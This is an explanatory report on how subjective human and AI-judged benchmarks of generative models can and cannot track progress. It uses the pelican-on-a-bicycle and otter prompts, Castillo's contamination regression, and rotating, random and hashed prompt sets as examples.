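# Subjective benchmarks of generative models: whether they can track progress, and how to keep human ratings consistent

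## What subjective benchmarks are and what tracking progress requires

A subjective benchmark is a repeated test of generative models (AI systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video) in which the scores come from judgment or taste. Nobody can write an answer key for a watercolour, a bedtime story or a synthetic voice, as a teacher can for an arithmetic test, so people rate them instead. Developers and the public often read these ratings as a record of progress. If people rate a picture from this year's model above one from last year's, other conditions must also hold before the difference shows that the models improved.

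### From a prompt to a score

A hypothetical design studio tests picture generators once a year. In 2025 a member of staff types the prompt "a lighthouse in fog, in watercolour", and a model returns a picture. Most generators are partly random, so the same prompt would give a somewhat different picture on a second try. Twenty-five colleagues each answer the question "How good is this?" on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings average 3.9. In 2026 the studio repeats the test with a newer model, and the average is 4.3.

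The newer model may well be better. But the rise of 0.4 could also have come from elsewhere in the chain:

- the prompt, if the new model's developer had trained it on many pictures of lighthouses
- the output, if someone showed the raters the best of ten pictures in 2026 and the first attempt in 2025
- the raters, if different colleagues took part or the same ones had changed their minds about what deserves a 4
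- the question, if "How good is this?" had become "How realistic is this?"
- luck in the averaging.

Luck is the easiest of these to estimate. If individual ratings typically lie about 1 point from their average, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28 points. Even with no real change, the two averages would differ by 0.4 points or more about one time in six. Adding raters would shrink this error, but it would not correct for a reworded question or a change of standard that all the raters share.

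The studio's colleagues gave absolute ratings, scoring one output at a time. The studio could instead have asked for pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs from the same prompt and chooses the better one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that a comparison depends on the difference between two things in view, while an absolute rating depends on a standard that the rater holds in mind. Comparisons therefore rely less on memory, but they also give less information about how good the outputs are, because the rater chooses a winner even when both are bad.

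### Three benchmarks in use

In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) gave sixteen language models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a model that produces only text can still draw one. Willison doubted that an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle already existed for the models to have learned from. The test has one prompt and, in practice, one main rater, and Willison (2026) calls it "my deeply unscientific benchmark".

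Speech researchers use a more formal method, the mean opinion score (MOS), in which listeners rate clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and researchers average the ratings. *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (2026) describes this method as standardized. A comparison version helps when absolute scores bunch together at the top. In the listening tests of *TTSDS2* (2025), listeners heard two clips and rated one against the other from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

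Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Their votes determine a widely cited ranking. The site started with chatbots and now also covers pictures and video.

Arena's voting procedure combines both kinds of response. A visitor types any prompt, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers side by side, without names so that voters can't reward a brand. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, follow-up prompts go to the same two models until the visitor votes. The names then appear, and the site draws new models for the next response. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking counts only votes cast before the names appear, and it excludes votes from a separate mode in which visitors pick the models themselves.

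Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparison because they doubted that a large public would follow a single grading rubric. But voters who could not pick a winner could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", and "both are bad" is an absolute rating. LMArena, as the site called itself for a time, told visitors that this option meant neither response was "up to your standards", so the rating depends on each visitor's own standards.

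Chen and colleagues express this as a rule. Let *a* and *b* be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let *r* be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers when max(*a*, *b*) < *r*, and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose two voters both perceive the answers' quality as 6 and 5. The voter whose threshold is 4 chooses the first answer, while the voter whose threshold is 7 presses "both are bad".

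### Why people do the judging

Programs can score pictures and text faster and more cheaply than people can, but it is hard to find a program that measures the right thing. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which launched the site, argues that chatbots face open-ended requests and that a program to grade the replies is very hard to write. The case for human ratings is more direct in speech. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) point out that people are usually the ones who will listen to a synthetic voice, and therefore expect papers on speech synthesis to include a listening test or justify leaving it out.

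*HYPE* (2019), a paper on image generators, criticised both the automatic measures and the human tests then in use. The automatic measures were noisy, indirect proxies, and one of the most widely used did not correlate with human judgments of generated faces. The human tests were improvised, and small details of their design could change the results drastically. The paper compared measuring progress under these conditions to "hill-climbing on noise". A researcher who keeps every change that raises a noisy score will keep some that raised it only by chance.

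AI models now do some of this grading, but Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPHERE*, advise researchers to check the results against human perception. According to *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), human ratings are more valid than automatic metrics because they come closer to experience, but less reliable because they are less consistent.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. It has several forms, so two raters may agree with each other today and both give a different answer next year. For tracking progress, stability over time matters most, but researchers seldom check it. Ma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers on systems that people use together with a language model, and found that the reliability checks dealt almost exclusively with agreement between raters. None of the papers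 measured the same thing again later (a test-retest check).

Validity is how far a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Under the US professional standards for educational and psychological testing, quoted in Shepard (2016), evidence and theory must "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests", so a score can be valid for one use and not for another. The studio's ratings might be a sound basis for choosing between two generators that colleagues judged on the same afternoon, but a poor basis for saying that generators have improved since 2025. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers must examine validity afresh whenever they use a measuring instrument in a new context. A new year, with new models and perhaps new raters, can reasonably be considered a new context.

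Agreement between raters is no guarantee of validity. Suppose that three listeners rate how natural three synthetic voices sound, and that nobody has equalised the volume:

| Voice | Volume | Mispronounced words | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loud | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Quiet | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three listeners agree on every clip, so any agreement statistic would be perfect. But they ranked the voice with the most mistakes first, because they all mistook loudness for quality. The numbers are made up, but Cooper and colleagues warn testers that differences in volume affect ratings of naturalness.

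Caban (2026) discusses a similar case in *Measurement Without Validity*, where a panel agrees perfectly about distorted material, and calls it a "high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing". Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity but add that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. They discuss text labelling, where inconsistent labels point to a mistake or an unsuitable set of categories. The prerequisite is looser for judgements of taste, because two people can differ over a watercolour without either being mistaken, and some of the disagreement reflects real differences within the audience.

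### Three conditions for tracking progress

A rise in the scores of a subjective benchmark is evidence of progress only if:

- the test still separates better models from worse ones
- the yardstick stays put between the two dates
- the score still goes with abilities that people care about.

As models improve, a test can lose its ability to separate them, even if the test stays the same. If last year's model averaged 4.8 out of 5, this year's can score at most 0.2 points higher, however much better it is. Cooper and colleagues see abundant evidence that the ordinary MOS test of naturalness has reached this state, called saturation. The same problem occurs at the bottom of a scale. In the time-limited version of the test in *HYPE*, two weak face generators tied for last place because raters spotted the fakes from both at the shortest exposure. A version without time limits separated the two.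 Flat scores may therefore mean either that models have stopped improving or that the scale cannot register their improvement.

The yardstick includes everything that affects the score apart from the model: the prompts, the raters, the wording of the question, the other items in the session and the standard that raters apply. Leave luck aside, suppose that only the raters' standard can move, and the studio's result becomes

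change in score = change in quality − change in strictness.

The score rose by 0.4. The pictures improved by 0.7 if the raters had become stricter by 0.3 points, but got worse by 0.1 if the raters had become more lenient by 0.5 points. The studio cannot tell how much of the change came from the pictures and how much from the raters unless it collects more data, such as a fresh rating of the 2025 picture in 2026.

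Raters' standards do change over time. Chen and colleagues looked at fourteen pairs of unchanged models that Arena's visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Someone using those votes to track quality would have wrongly concluded that the models were getting worse.

In speech research, the standard behind a mean opinion score (MOS) can differ even between two tests run in the same month. Cooper and colleagues tell reviewers that MOS values from separate listening tests cannot be meaningfully compared, and that a team comparing its system with older ones should include the older ones in its own test. A score of 4.2 in a 2023 paper and 4.4 in a 2026 paper therefore do not, by themselves, show that synthetic voices improved. MOS also covers several different quantities. The International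 Telecommunication Union (ITU), which issues technical standards for telephony, introduced terms for them in *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* because readers could mistake a score for listening quality for one about conversation, or a computer model's output for the opinion of human listeners. A companion standard, ITU (2016), sets out the minimum information that should accompany a MOS value.

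The last condition is validity over time. A score may correlate with a useful ability for some years and then stop. Few people need a picture of a pelican on a bicycle, so the drawing matters mainly as a sign of other skills, such as writing code or planning a picture. It is unclear how good a sign it is. In November 2026 Willison (2026) ran the prompt on Meta's Muse Ember model at each of its six reasoning levels, which set how much work the model does before it answers. The drawings did not improve consistently with the level, and one attempt failed to produce a complete picture. With only one drawing per level, this could be chance, or it could mean that the quality of the drawing depends little on whatever the extra reasoning improves.

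Vague questions make the link harder to check. Cooper and colleagues call "naturalness" underspecified because impressions of it depend on the context and the listener. "How good is this?" is also underspecified, since raters might take it to mean faithfulness to the prompt, absence of drawing errors or beauty. Wallach and colleagues recommend defining the concept explicitly before designing the rating task, so that people can debate the definition separately from the method. The studio skipped that step. If its raters marked pictures down for misshapen lighthouses in 2025, and the generators had stopped drawing them that way by 2026, the raters may have begun to grade composition and colour instead. The two averages would then measure different abilities under the same label.

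## Fixed test prompts and how they stop being informative

Reusing a prompt word for word seems to be the easiest way to keep part of a benchmark constant. Anyone can compare the old and new pictures side by side without arguing about whether this year's prompt is as hard as last year's. But an unchanged prompt can become less informative as models improve and as the prompt becomes famous. Two informal tests, Willison's pelican on a bicycle and business professor Ethan Mollick's favourite, an otter on a plane, have run long enough to show how this happens.

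### The pelican test from 2024 to 2026

When Willison first ran the prompt in October 2024, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the drawings were crude. In one by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bicycle was two circles with a triangle between them, and the pelican was a grey oval with a beak like a banana. Drawings this crude left plenty of room for models to improve and to differ.

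By June 2025 Willison had about 30 drawings, too many to compare by eye. *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress*, AI Engineer's summary of a conference talk, describes how he paired them in 500 matchups and had an AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, choose the better drawing in each and explain its choice. The judging cost 18 cents. Each drawing then received an Elo-style rating, a measure of strength like those used in chess, based on its wins and losses.

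Each drawing took part in about 33 matchups (500 × 2 / 30), probably enough for a fairly steady ranking of the drawings, at least by this judge's preferences. Ranking the models requires more than one drawing from each, because if a model's only drawing happens to be bad, extra matchups will just confirm that the drawing is bad.

Looking back in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026), Willison judged that for about a year the drawings were nevertheless a surprisingly good guide to how capable the models were at other tasks. He gives no correlation coefficient.

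The link weakened during 2026. In April, Willison got a better pelican from a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop than from Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released the same day and which got the bicycle frame wrong. Willison (2026) wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that this mainly showed that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark", and did not take it as proof that the Qwen model was more capable.

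In July Willison called the connection "mostly severed". GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew better pelicans than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Willison did not believe it was in the same class as Fable. The prompt also does not test the ability that Willison considers most important in current models, using software tools reliably as a conversation grows longer.

Willison still runs the test, partly because it forces a first try of every new model and gives a rough idea of its cost. In September, Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, wrote that the most interesting comparisons were now within a family of models and between the reasoning levels of one model. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 were as follows (a token is a word or a fragment of one):

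| Reasoning level | Output tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,998 | 24 seconds | $0.10 |
| Medium | 1,977 | 23 seconds | $0.10 |
| High | 2,612 | 30 seconds | $0.13 |
| Extra high | 36,767 | 7 min 51 s | $1.83 |
| Max | 65,927 | 13 min 54 s | $3.30 |

The model appeared to skip reasoning at the two lowest levels, and the "high" drawing was not much different from the drawings at those levels. The "max" drawing was the best pelican Willison had seen from an Anthropic model, but it cost 33 times as much as the "low" one. These results are useful for choosing a setting, but they are more about the model's cost and behaviour than its general ability.

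Willison (2026), in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew a better pelican at its lowest level than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did at any level. Successive models from one company probably share much of their training, so a better drawing is less likely to reflect different priorities than when the models come from different companies. However, a company may start working on SVG drawing between two releases.

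### The otter on a plane

Mollick began the test on a flight with a daughter who loved otters, by typing "otter on a plane using wifi" into an image generator. The newsletter One Useful Thing later carried Mollick's year-by-year comparison of results from one generator, Midjourney. The picture from early 2022 looked like melted fur. By the end of that year the otter was recognisable, but it had too many fingers and a strange keyboard. The 2023 otter looked like a photograph, but the keyboard and the plane's windows were still wrong. Lighting and position improved in 2024, and Mollick considered the 2025 picture excellent.

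After that, there was little left for the prompt to measure. Mollick moved on to video and to otters drawn in TikZ, a programming language for scientific diagrams that is poorly suited to drawing animals. Thinking Aides' *What’s Wrong with This Picture?* quotes a later prompt in which Mollick asks for otter scientists at a whiteboard demonstrating that the otter test "has been passed", with a wall of photographs as proof.

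That longer prompt separated the models again. *What's Wrong with This Picture?* compares four pictures made from it by Google and OpenAI models, and finds that only the plainest met every requirement. The most photorealistic picture had whiteboard sketches that did not match their captions, and some of its otters held phones or tablets instead of laptops. A rater who asked only which picture looked most impressive would have missed these errors. Whether a prompt still separates models therefore depends on the rater's question as well as on the prompt. The original prompt was never strict. It allowed river otters, which every picture showed for years, although Mollick's daughter preferred sea otters.

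Mollick kept the best of the first four pictures each time, which also affects the record. If the quality of a model's pictures follows a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation better than the model's typical picture. Applying the same rule every year helps, but the size of this advantage depends on how much the model's pictures vary in quality. If the standard deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.4 points between two models, the advantage would shrink by about 0.6 points, and the series would understate the improvement in the typical picture by that amount. Mollick did find that newer generators needed less luck, although they still needed some.

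### Four ways a prompt fails

The two histories contain several different problems, and each calls for a different check.

| What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Every model does well | A harder prompt on which the models differ again |
| Companies train models on the prompt | Similar but unfamiliar prompts on which the same models do worse |
| The skill comes apart from general ability | Scores on other tasks that no longer rise and fall with the drawings |
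| One sample per model is mostly luck | More samples per model, which change the order |

The otter prompt is saturated, meaning that every good model does well on it. The pelican prompt is close to saturated. A Hacker News commenter called it "a solved benchmark" in September 2026, and in October, Willison (2026), in *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, described all the drawings from Google's Gemini 4 Argon as excellent. But in the same month, Meta's Muse Wonder left a bar out of the bicycle frame, and Kimi K3.1 Pro put both of the pelican's legs on the same side of the frame, each at its highest reasoning level. Willison has also used a more detailed pelican prompt, which gives models more to get wrong.

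In July 2026, Willison reported that the quality of the drawings no longer ranked models in the same order as the models' other abilities did. Saturation cannot explain this, because the drawings still differed clearly in quality.

A likely reason is that companies had begun to improve different skills. When progress raises most skills together, almost any hard task, even a silly one, will separate strong models from weak ones. According to Willison, OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 training their models to write better code, especially as agents that work through a task step by step. Google is the only company he knows of whose staff have worked specifically on SVG. So a better pelican may reflect a company's priorities more than its model's overall ability.

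Luck is harder to rule out, because Willison usually publishes one drawing per model or per reasoning level. Suppose one model's drawings would average 0.5 points higher than another's in the long run, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With one drawing each, the weaker model will win about one time in three. With ten drawings each, it will have the higher average about one time in twelve. The laptop model's surprising win over Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to luck. Luck is less likely to explain the whole trend, since Willison reported several such reversals within a few months.

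### The dispute over training on famous prompts

Contamination is the presence of test prompts, or answers to them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident when a company trains a model on web pages that contain the test, such as the pages where Willison published the drawings. But accidental contamination doesn't necessarily raise a score. Most of the early drawings were bad, and Willison (2025) pointed out in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a model trained on them would draw some very strange pelicans.

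Deliberate training is the more common suspicion, and companies do have a motive, since Willison's pelicans are often among the most popular comments when Hacker News discusses a new model. In December 2026 a China Telecom executive, He Zhongjiang, had to respond at a conference to a failed pelican video made by the company's Xing4.1-Preview model. IT之家's *中国电信高管回应大模型生成“鹈鹕骑车”视频翻车* (2026) reports that he found the video funny and complained that good examples do not spread. The company had reviewed the failure internally and promised much better 3D animation in the next month's version. This shows that a famous prompt can influence what developers fix, though none of it amounts to training on pelicans.

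Willison's main argument against the suspicion that companies train models for the pelican test is that they would get caught. If a model produced an excellent pelican on a bicycle, Willison would test it on other creatures and vehicles, and a sharp drop in quality would reveal the training. Willison added that the best pelicans of the time still looked "laughably awful", so any such training was not working well. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had also denied the charge: "we do not hill climb on svg art".

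The argument from bad drawings is weaker than the argument from detection, because bad drawings show only that nobody had successfully trained a model for the pelican prompt. Someone may have tried and failed. The drawings have also improved a great deal since November 2025.

Someone has to make the comparison to detect narrow training, and the early attempts gave mixed results. A reader who suspected that GLM-5.1 had been trained for pelicans suggested an opossum on an e-scooter, and Willison got an animated drawing that no other model had come close to. But when Topfi, a commenter on Hacker News, asked for a sloth on a skateboard from the same Qwen model whose pelican had beaten Claude Opus 4.7, the result was, in Topfi's words, "barely recognisable as anything". A good pelican and a poor sloth fit the pattern that Willison said would expose narrow training, but this is a single drawing,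 and a sloth may simply be harder to draw.

### Castillo's experiment

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, replaced such spot checks with a grid. (The title is slang for tuning a model to do well on the pelican.) Castillo, a programmer, combined eight animals with six vehicles and kept the rest of Willison's wording almost unchanged:

- the animals were pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat
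- the vehicles were bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat.

Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, which made 1,008 images. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Castillo requested the same reasoning effort from all of them and asked again whenever a model returned no usable drawing, which took only 11 retries in total.

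An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated each image from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense. The image's score was the average of the three ratings. If a lab had trained for the test, Castillo expected its pelicans to score higher than usual for pelicans, its bicycles to score higher than usual for bicycles, or the exact combination to score higher than both.

The plain rankings showed no sign of this. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, behind cats, whales, raccoons, herons and antelopes. Bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, almost level with planes. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Castillo had also looked through the images before the analysis and found no model whose pelicans on bicycles stood out clearly from its other drawings.

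But a low rank may only mean that the subject is hard to draw. A bicycle needs a frame joined to two equal wheels, along with pedals, a seat and handlebars, and the AI judge found one of these parts missing or disconnected in two-thirds of the bicycle images. Planes, by contrast, came last because some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it. A second AI model found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane images.

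To allow for difficulty, Castillo fitted a regression, which splits each score into parts:

score = lab + combination + lab's pelican boost + lab's bicycle boost + lab's extra boost for the exact pair + chance variation.

The "lab" part covers how well a lab's model draws in general, and the "combination" part covers how hard each of the 48 subjects is across all labs. The boosts apply only to images with a pelican, a bicycle or both, and measure how much a lab differs from the average lab on those images.

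| Boost | Images per lab | Estimates in points | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican on any vehicle | 18 | −0.11 to +0.14 | 0.25 or more |
| Any animal on a bicycle | 24 | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.11 and 0.022 |
| Extra for a pelican on a bicycle | 3 | highest +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | 0.12 |

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the lab had no real advantage or disadvantage. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only Gemini's result for bicycles was statistically significant. Castillo called GLM-5.2's result the closest thing to a signal in the experiment, but still consistent with chance.

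Castillo also looked for memorised scenes. All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle faced right, and no other combination was so uniform. But 60% of all the images faced right, and the bicycle was one of the two vehicles most often drawn that way. Photographers usually show a bicycle from its right side, where the chain and gears are, so the models could have learned this direction from ordinary pictures of bicycles.

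In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, a short post that borrows Castillo's title, Willison (2026) praised the work as far more diligent than Willison's own random checks.

### What the experiment could have missed

The experiment is good evidence that no single lab gained a large advantage over the others by training heavily on this prompt. It is weaker evidence against several other possibilities.

The regression cannot detect training on the prompt if every lab gained equally from it. Suppose a pelican on a bicycle would score 3.0 without special training, and every lab's training raised it to 3.5. The regression would assign the extra 0.5 points to the "combination" part, as if the subject were easier, and every lab's estimated boost would be zero. If only six of the seven labs had trained on the prompt and each gained 0.5 points, the average gain would be 0.43. Those six would show boosts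 of only +0.07, while the lab that had not trained would show −0.43 and look like the outlier.

The plain rankings put some limit on how much shared training could have helped the pelican, since it evidently did not lift the pelican to the top. But nobody knows where the pelican would have ranked without it. Models released before October 2024 could provide that baseline by drawing the same grid. Shared training would become more plausible if the pelican on a bicycle ranked much lower among their drawings than among those of the newer models.

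Gemini's bicycle result, by contrast, may be a false alarm. Testing three boosts for each of seven labs makes 21 tests, so about one p-value (21 × 0.05 = 1.05) should fall below the 0.05 threshold by chance even if no lab had any advantage. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value of 0.022 is well above that.

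The experiment could also have missed small effects. The figures for GLM-5.2 imply a standard error of about 0.23 points, so the true boost could plausibly be anywhere between −0.1 and +0.8. A real boost of 0.3 points would be statistically significant at the 0.05 level only about one time in four. The experiment would detect a boost four times out of five only if it were at least about 0.6 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Using twelve drawings per combination instead of three would roughly halve the standard error.

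Extra drawings would be most useful for GLM-5.2, because Willison had singled out its pelicans two days before Castillo published. A real boost would not prove that Z.ai trained on the prompt, but it would help explain how GLM-5.2 could draw better than stronger models. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because they came from an AI judge whose errors may vary by subject or lab.

The grid is worst at detecting training on the whole class of animals on vehicles. A lab that trained on hundreds of such pairs would do better in all 48 combinations, and the regression would assign the improvement to the "lab" part, just as it would if the model were good at illustration in general. Willison's argument about getting caught has the same weakness, because testing other creatures on other vehicles would expose a lab only if it had trained on pelicans and bicycles alone.

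Google is the lab suspected of tuning its models for this kind of test prompt. When it announced Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it promoted the model's better SVG animation. Willison (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that Google's Jeff Dean also posted a video with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a limousine. In July, Willison was still not convinced that labs were training for the pelican, but he thought Google might have tuned Gemini for "any combination of an animal on a vehicle".

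Such training would not be cheating in the usual sense, since people do need SVG drawings and a model that can draw any animal on any vehicle has a useful skill. But it would make the drawings weaker evidence of the model's other abilities, which the test was meant to assess. Prompts from outside the class would show how far the skill extends. In October Willison asked Gemini 4 Argon for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars, which involves an animal but no vehicle. Giving a few dozen such prompts to several labs' models, with several drawings per prompt from each model, would show whether Gemini's lead is as large without vehicles.

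## Changing, hidden and randomly drawn test prompts

Willison's armadillo on Mars was a new prompt, so probably no company had trained a model for it. A benchmark can make it harder for companies to train for the test by routinely using new prompts or by keeping its prompts secret. But new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so scores can change even if the models have not.

### Swapping parts of a template

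The simplest approach is to keep the wording of a prompt and change the things it names. Tom Gally took the idea from the pelican test and wrote thirty prompts, with Claude's help, of the form "Generate an SVG of [A] [doing] [B]". They include an octopus operating a pipe organ and a starfish driving a bulldozer. *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), the project's website, shows drawings by ten models from a 2025 run and six newer models from a 2026 run. The 2026 run so far covers the first ten prompts, and its drawings of the octopus cost between 10 and 79 cents each.

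Thirty subjects test a model more fairly than one, and training on pelicans alone would help little with them. But Gally used the same prompts in both years, so they are also a fixed set, although a larger one. No model was included in both runs, but the runs are still comparable because the site keeps the old drawings next to the new ones and a rater can judge both on the same day.

Changing the subjects in a prompt template does not stop models from training on the template. GenEval, an older image test, uses templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", and a program checks the pictures. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) reports about 7,000 near-copies of these templates in the training set BLIP3o-60k. A model trained on the full set scored 84.95 on GenEval, while one trained without the near-copies scored 80.88. Some of the four-point difference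 may come from having less training data, but the result suggests that training on a template can noticeably raise a score.

### Drawing prompts at random

A tester can vary much more than two words by writing a grammar, which consists of lists of ingredients and rules for combining them. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) lists nine genres, five kinds of subject, eight kinds of scene, seven visual styles and eight kinds of sound. This gives 9 × 5 × 8 × 7 × 8 = 20,160 combinations, and an AI model turns each sampled combination into a request. In a similar fiction test, described in Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model writes 500 short stories, and each story must include ten randomly assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation.

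Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger grammar for image prompts in *DynT2I-Eval*. They split 14,845 long image descriptions into parts such as subject, environment, lighting and composition. These parts can form about 10¹² valid combinations, too many for anyone to prepare a picture for each.

The researchers also tested whether tuning a model for one set of prompts helps with another. They drew four sets of 500 prompts from the grammar and tried 26 combinations of generation settings for the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. According to one scoring program, the combination that scored best on the first set came 23rd, 21st and 22nd on the other three. It did worse than the default settings on one of those sets, and on the other two it kept only 14% of the advantage over the defaults that it had on the first set. But the researchers changed only the settings and did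 not train the model on the prompts. A company that trained on thousands of prompts from the same grammar might well do better on all four sets.

Random drawing has a statistical advantage over writing new prompts by hand. If the lists, the rules and the AI model that turns the ingredients into sentences all stay the same, every draw has the same difficulty on average. Two sets then differ in difficulty only by chance, and a tester can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. If the grammar saturates and the tester adds harder ingredients, the old and new sets no longer have the same average difficulty.

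### New prompts on a schedule

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a test of language models that replaces about a sixth of its questions each month and keeps the new ones private for a month. The other five-sixths are public, so companies can still train on them. Many questions use recent material, such as news articles and film synopses, which older models cannot have seen in training.

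The rankings before and after each of the first two updates were almost identical, with a rank correlation above 0.997 (1 means that two rankings are the same). But the average score of the models that took part in every edition fell by about 1.2%. These models had not changed, so the fall came from the questions. It was partly deliberate, because the maintainers prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks. Someone who compared raw averages from different months would therefore have underestimated how much newer models had improved.

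The maintainers could measure the fall only because they ran the older models again. They planned to keep at most 50 models on the list and test each on about 200 questions a month, which makes up to about 10,000 answers. A program can grade these answers cheaply because each question has a correct answer. White and colleagues give "write a travel guide to Hawaii" as an example of a request their method can't score. If three people rated each of 10,000 travel guides, the benchmark would need 30,000 ratings a month.

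### Prompts written by users

Prompts from real users are more varied and closer to what people want from a model. *WorldJen* (2026) uses human-written prompts for its video test because AI models tend to write prompts that are too similar to one another. The researchers narrowed about 1.7 million prompts to 3,754 after an AI model rated their suitability and difficulty.

This variety makes the set harder to control. Users may write vague requests, and their interests change. On Arena, where visitors supply the prompts, the mix can shift from month to month without anyone deciding that it should.

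The source of the prompts may affect which ability a test measures. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares three creative-writing tests with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Arena's creative-writing ranking, which uses visitors' prompts, had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro. The fiction test with ten random elements had a correlation of only 0.47, and EQ-Bench, which has 32 fixed prompts, was in between. The prompts can't explain all of this difference, because visitors vote on Arena, while AI judges grade the stories with random elements. Still, switching from one kind of prompt to another could change which ability a benchmark measures as well as its difficulty.

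### Prompts written to defeat current models

Another way to keep a test hard is to collect prompts on which current models fail. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people tried to fool a language model into answering wrongly, and other people checked that the answer was wrong. When models improved, the organisers started a new round with a stronger model as the target.

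The method delayed saturation. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best models of the time scored above 90% on older tests but could not exceed 50% on the second and third adversarial rounds. Each adversarial example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for the older tests. Examples also became harder to find, and in later rounds paid online workers fooled the target model in fewer than one in ten attempts.

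Creative work adds another difficulty, because a model's watercolour cannot be marked wrong the way its answer about a sentence can. Kiela and colleagues suggested asking a person whether the output is good enough. That is an absolute rating, so the choice of prompts would depend on their writers' standards.

Adversarial prompts can also be unfair to the model that people wrote them against. Suppose two image models are equally good, and each has a 30% chance of failing on any prompt. A tester tries 1,000 prompts on model A and keeps the roughly 300 on which it failed. Model A's recorded score on those prompts is 0%, while model B succeeds on about 70% of them. A would also succeed on about 70% if it tried again, so the tester should generate new outputs from A before comparing the two.

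New outputs don't help if A's failures come from a lasting weakness, such as drawing hands badly. A set with many prompts for hands would then underrate A for as long as the set was in use. *InfiHall-Bench* (2026) used an AI model to write image prompts likely to expose failures in three versions of a generator called Infinity. Such prompts are useful for studying Infinity but a poor basis for ranking it against other generators. Kiela and colleagues recommended using several different models as targets to reduce this problem.

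### Private prompts and published hashes

Keeping test prompts secret prevents them from entering training data by accident. It protects less well against deliberate training, because testing a company's hosted model means sending the prompts to that company's servers. Scores can also leak information about the prompts. A developer who submits fifty versions of a model and releases the highest-scoring one has partly fitted the model to the hidden prompts without seeing them. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) therefore recommends limiting how often developers can submit.

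The main drawback of secret prompts is that outsiders can't check them. The tester might have chosen prompts that favour one model, or replaced some after seeing the results. Publishing a hash of the prompt file before the test rules out replacement. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. When the prompts are no longer in use, the tester publishes them, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file is the same.

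Outsiders can guess a short prompt and check the guess. Someone who suspects that the file contains only "a lighthouse in fog, in watercolour" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the file's hash. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

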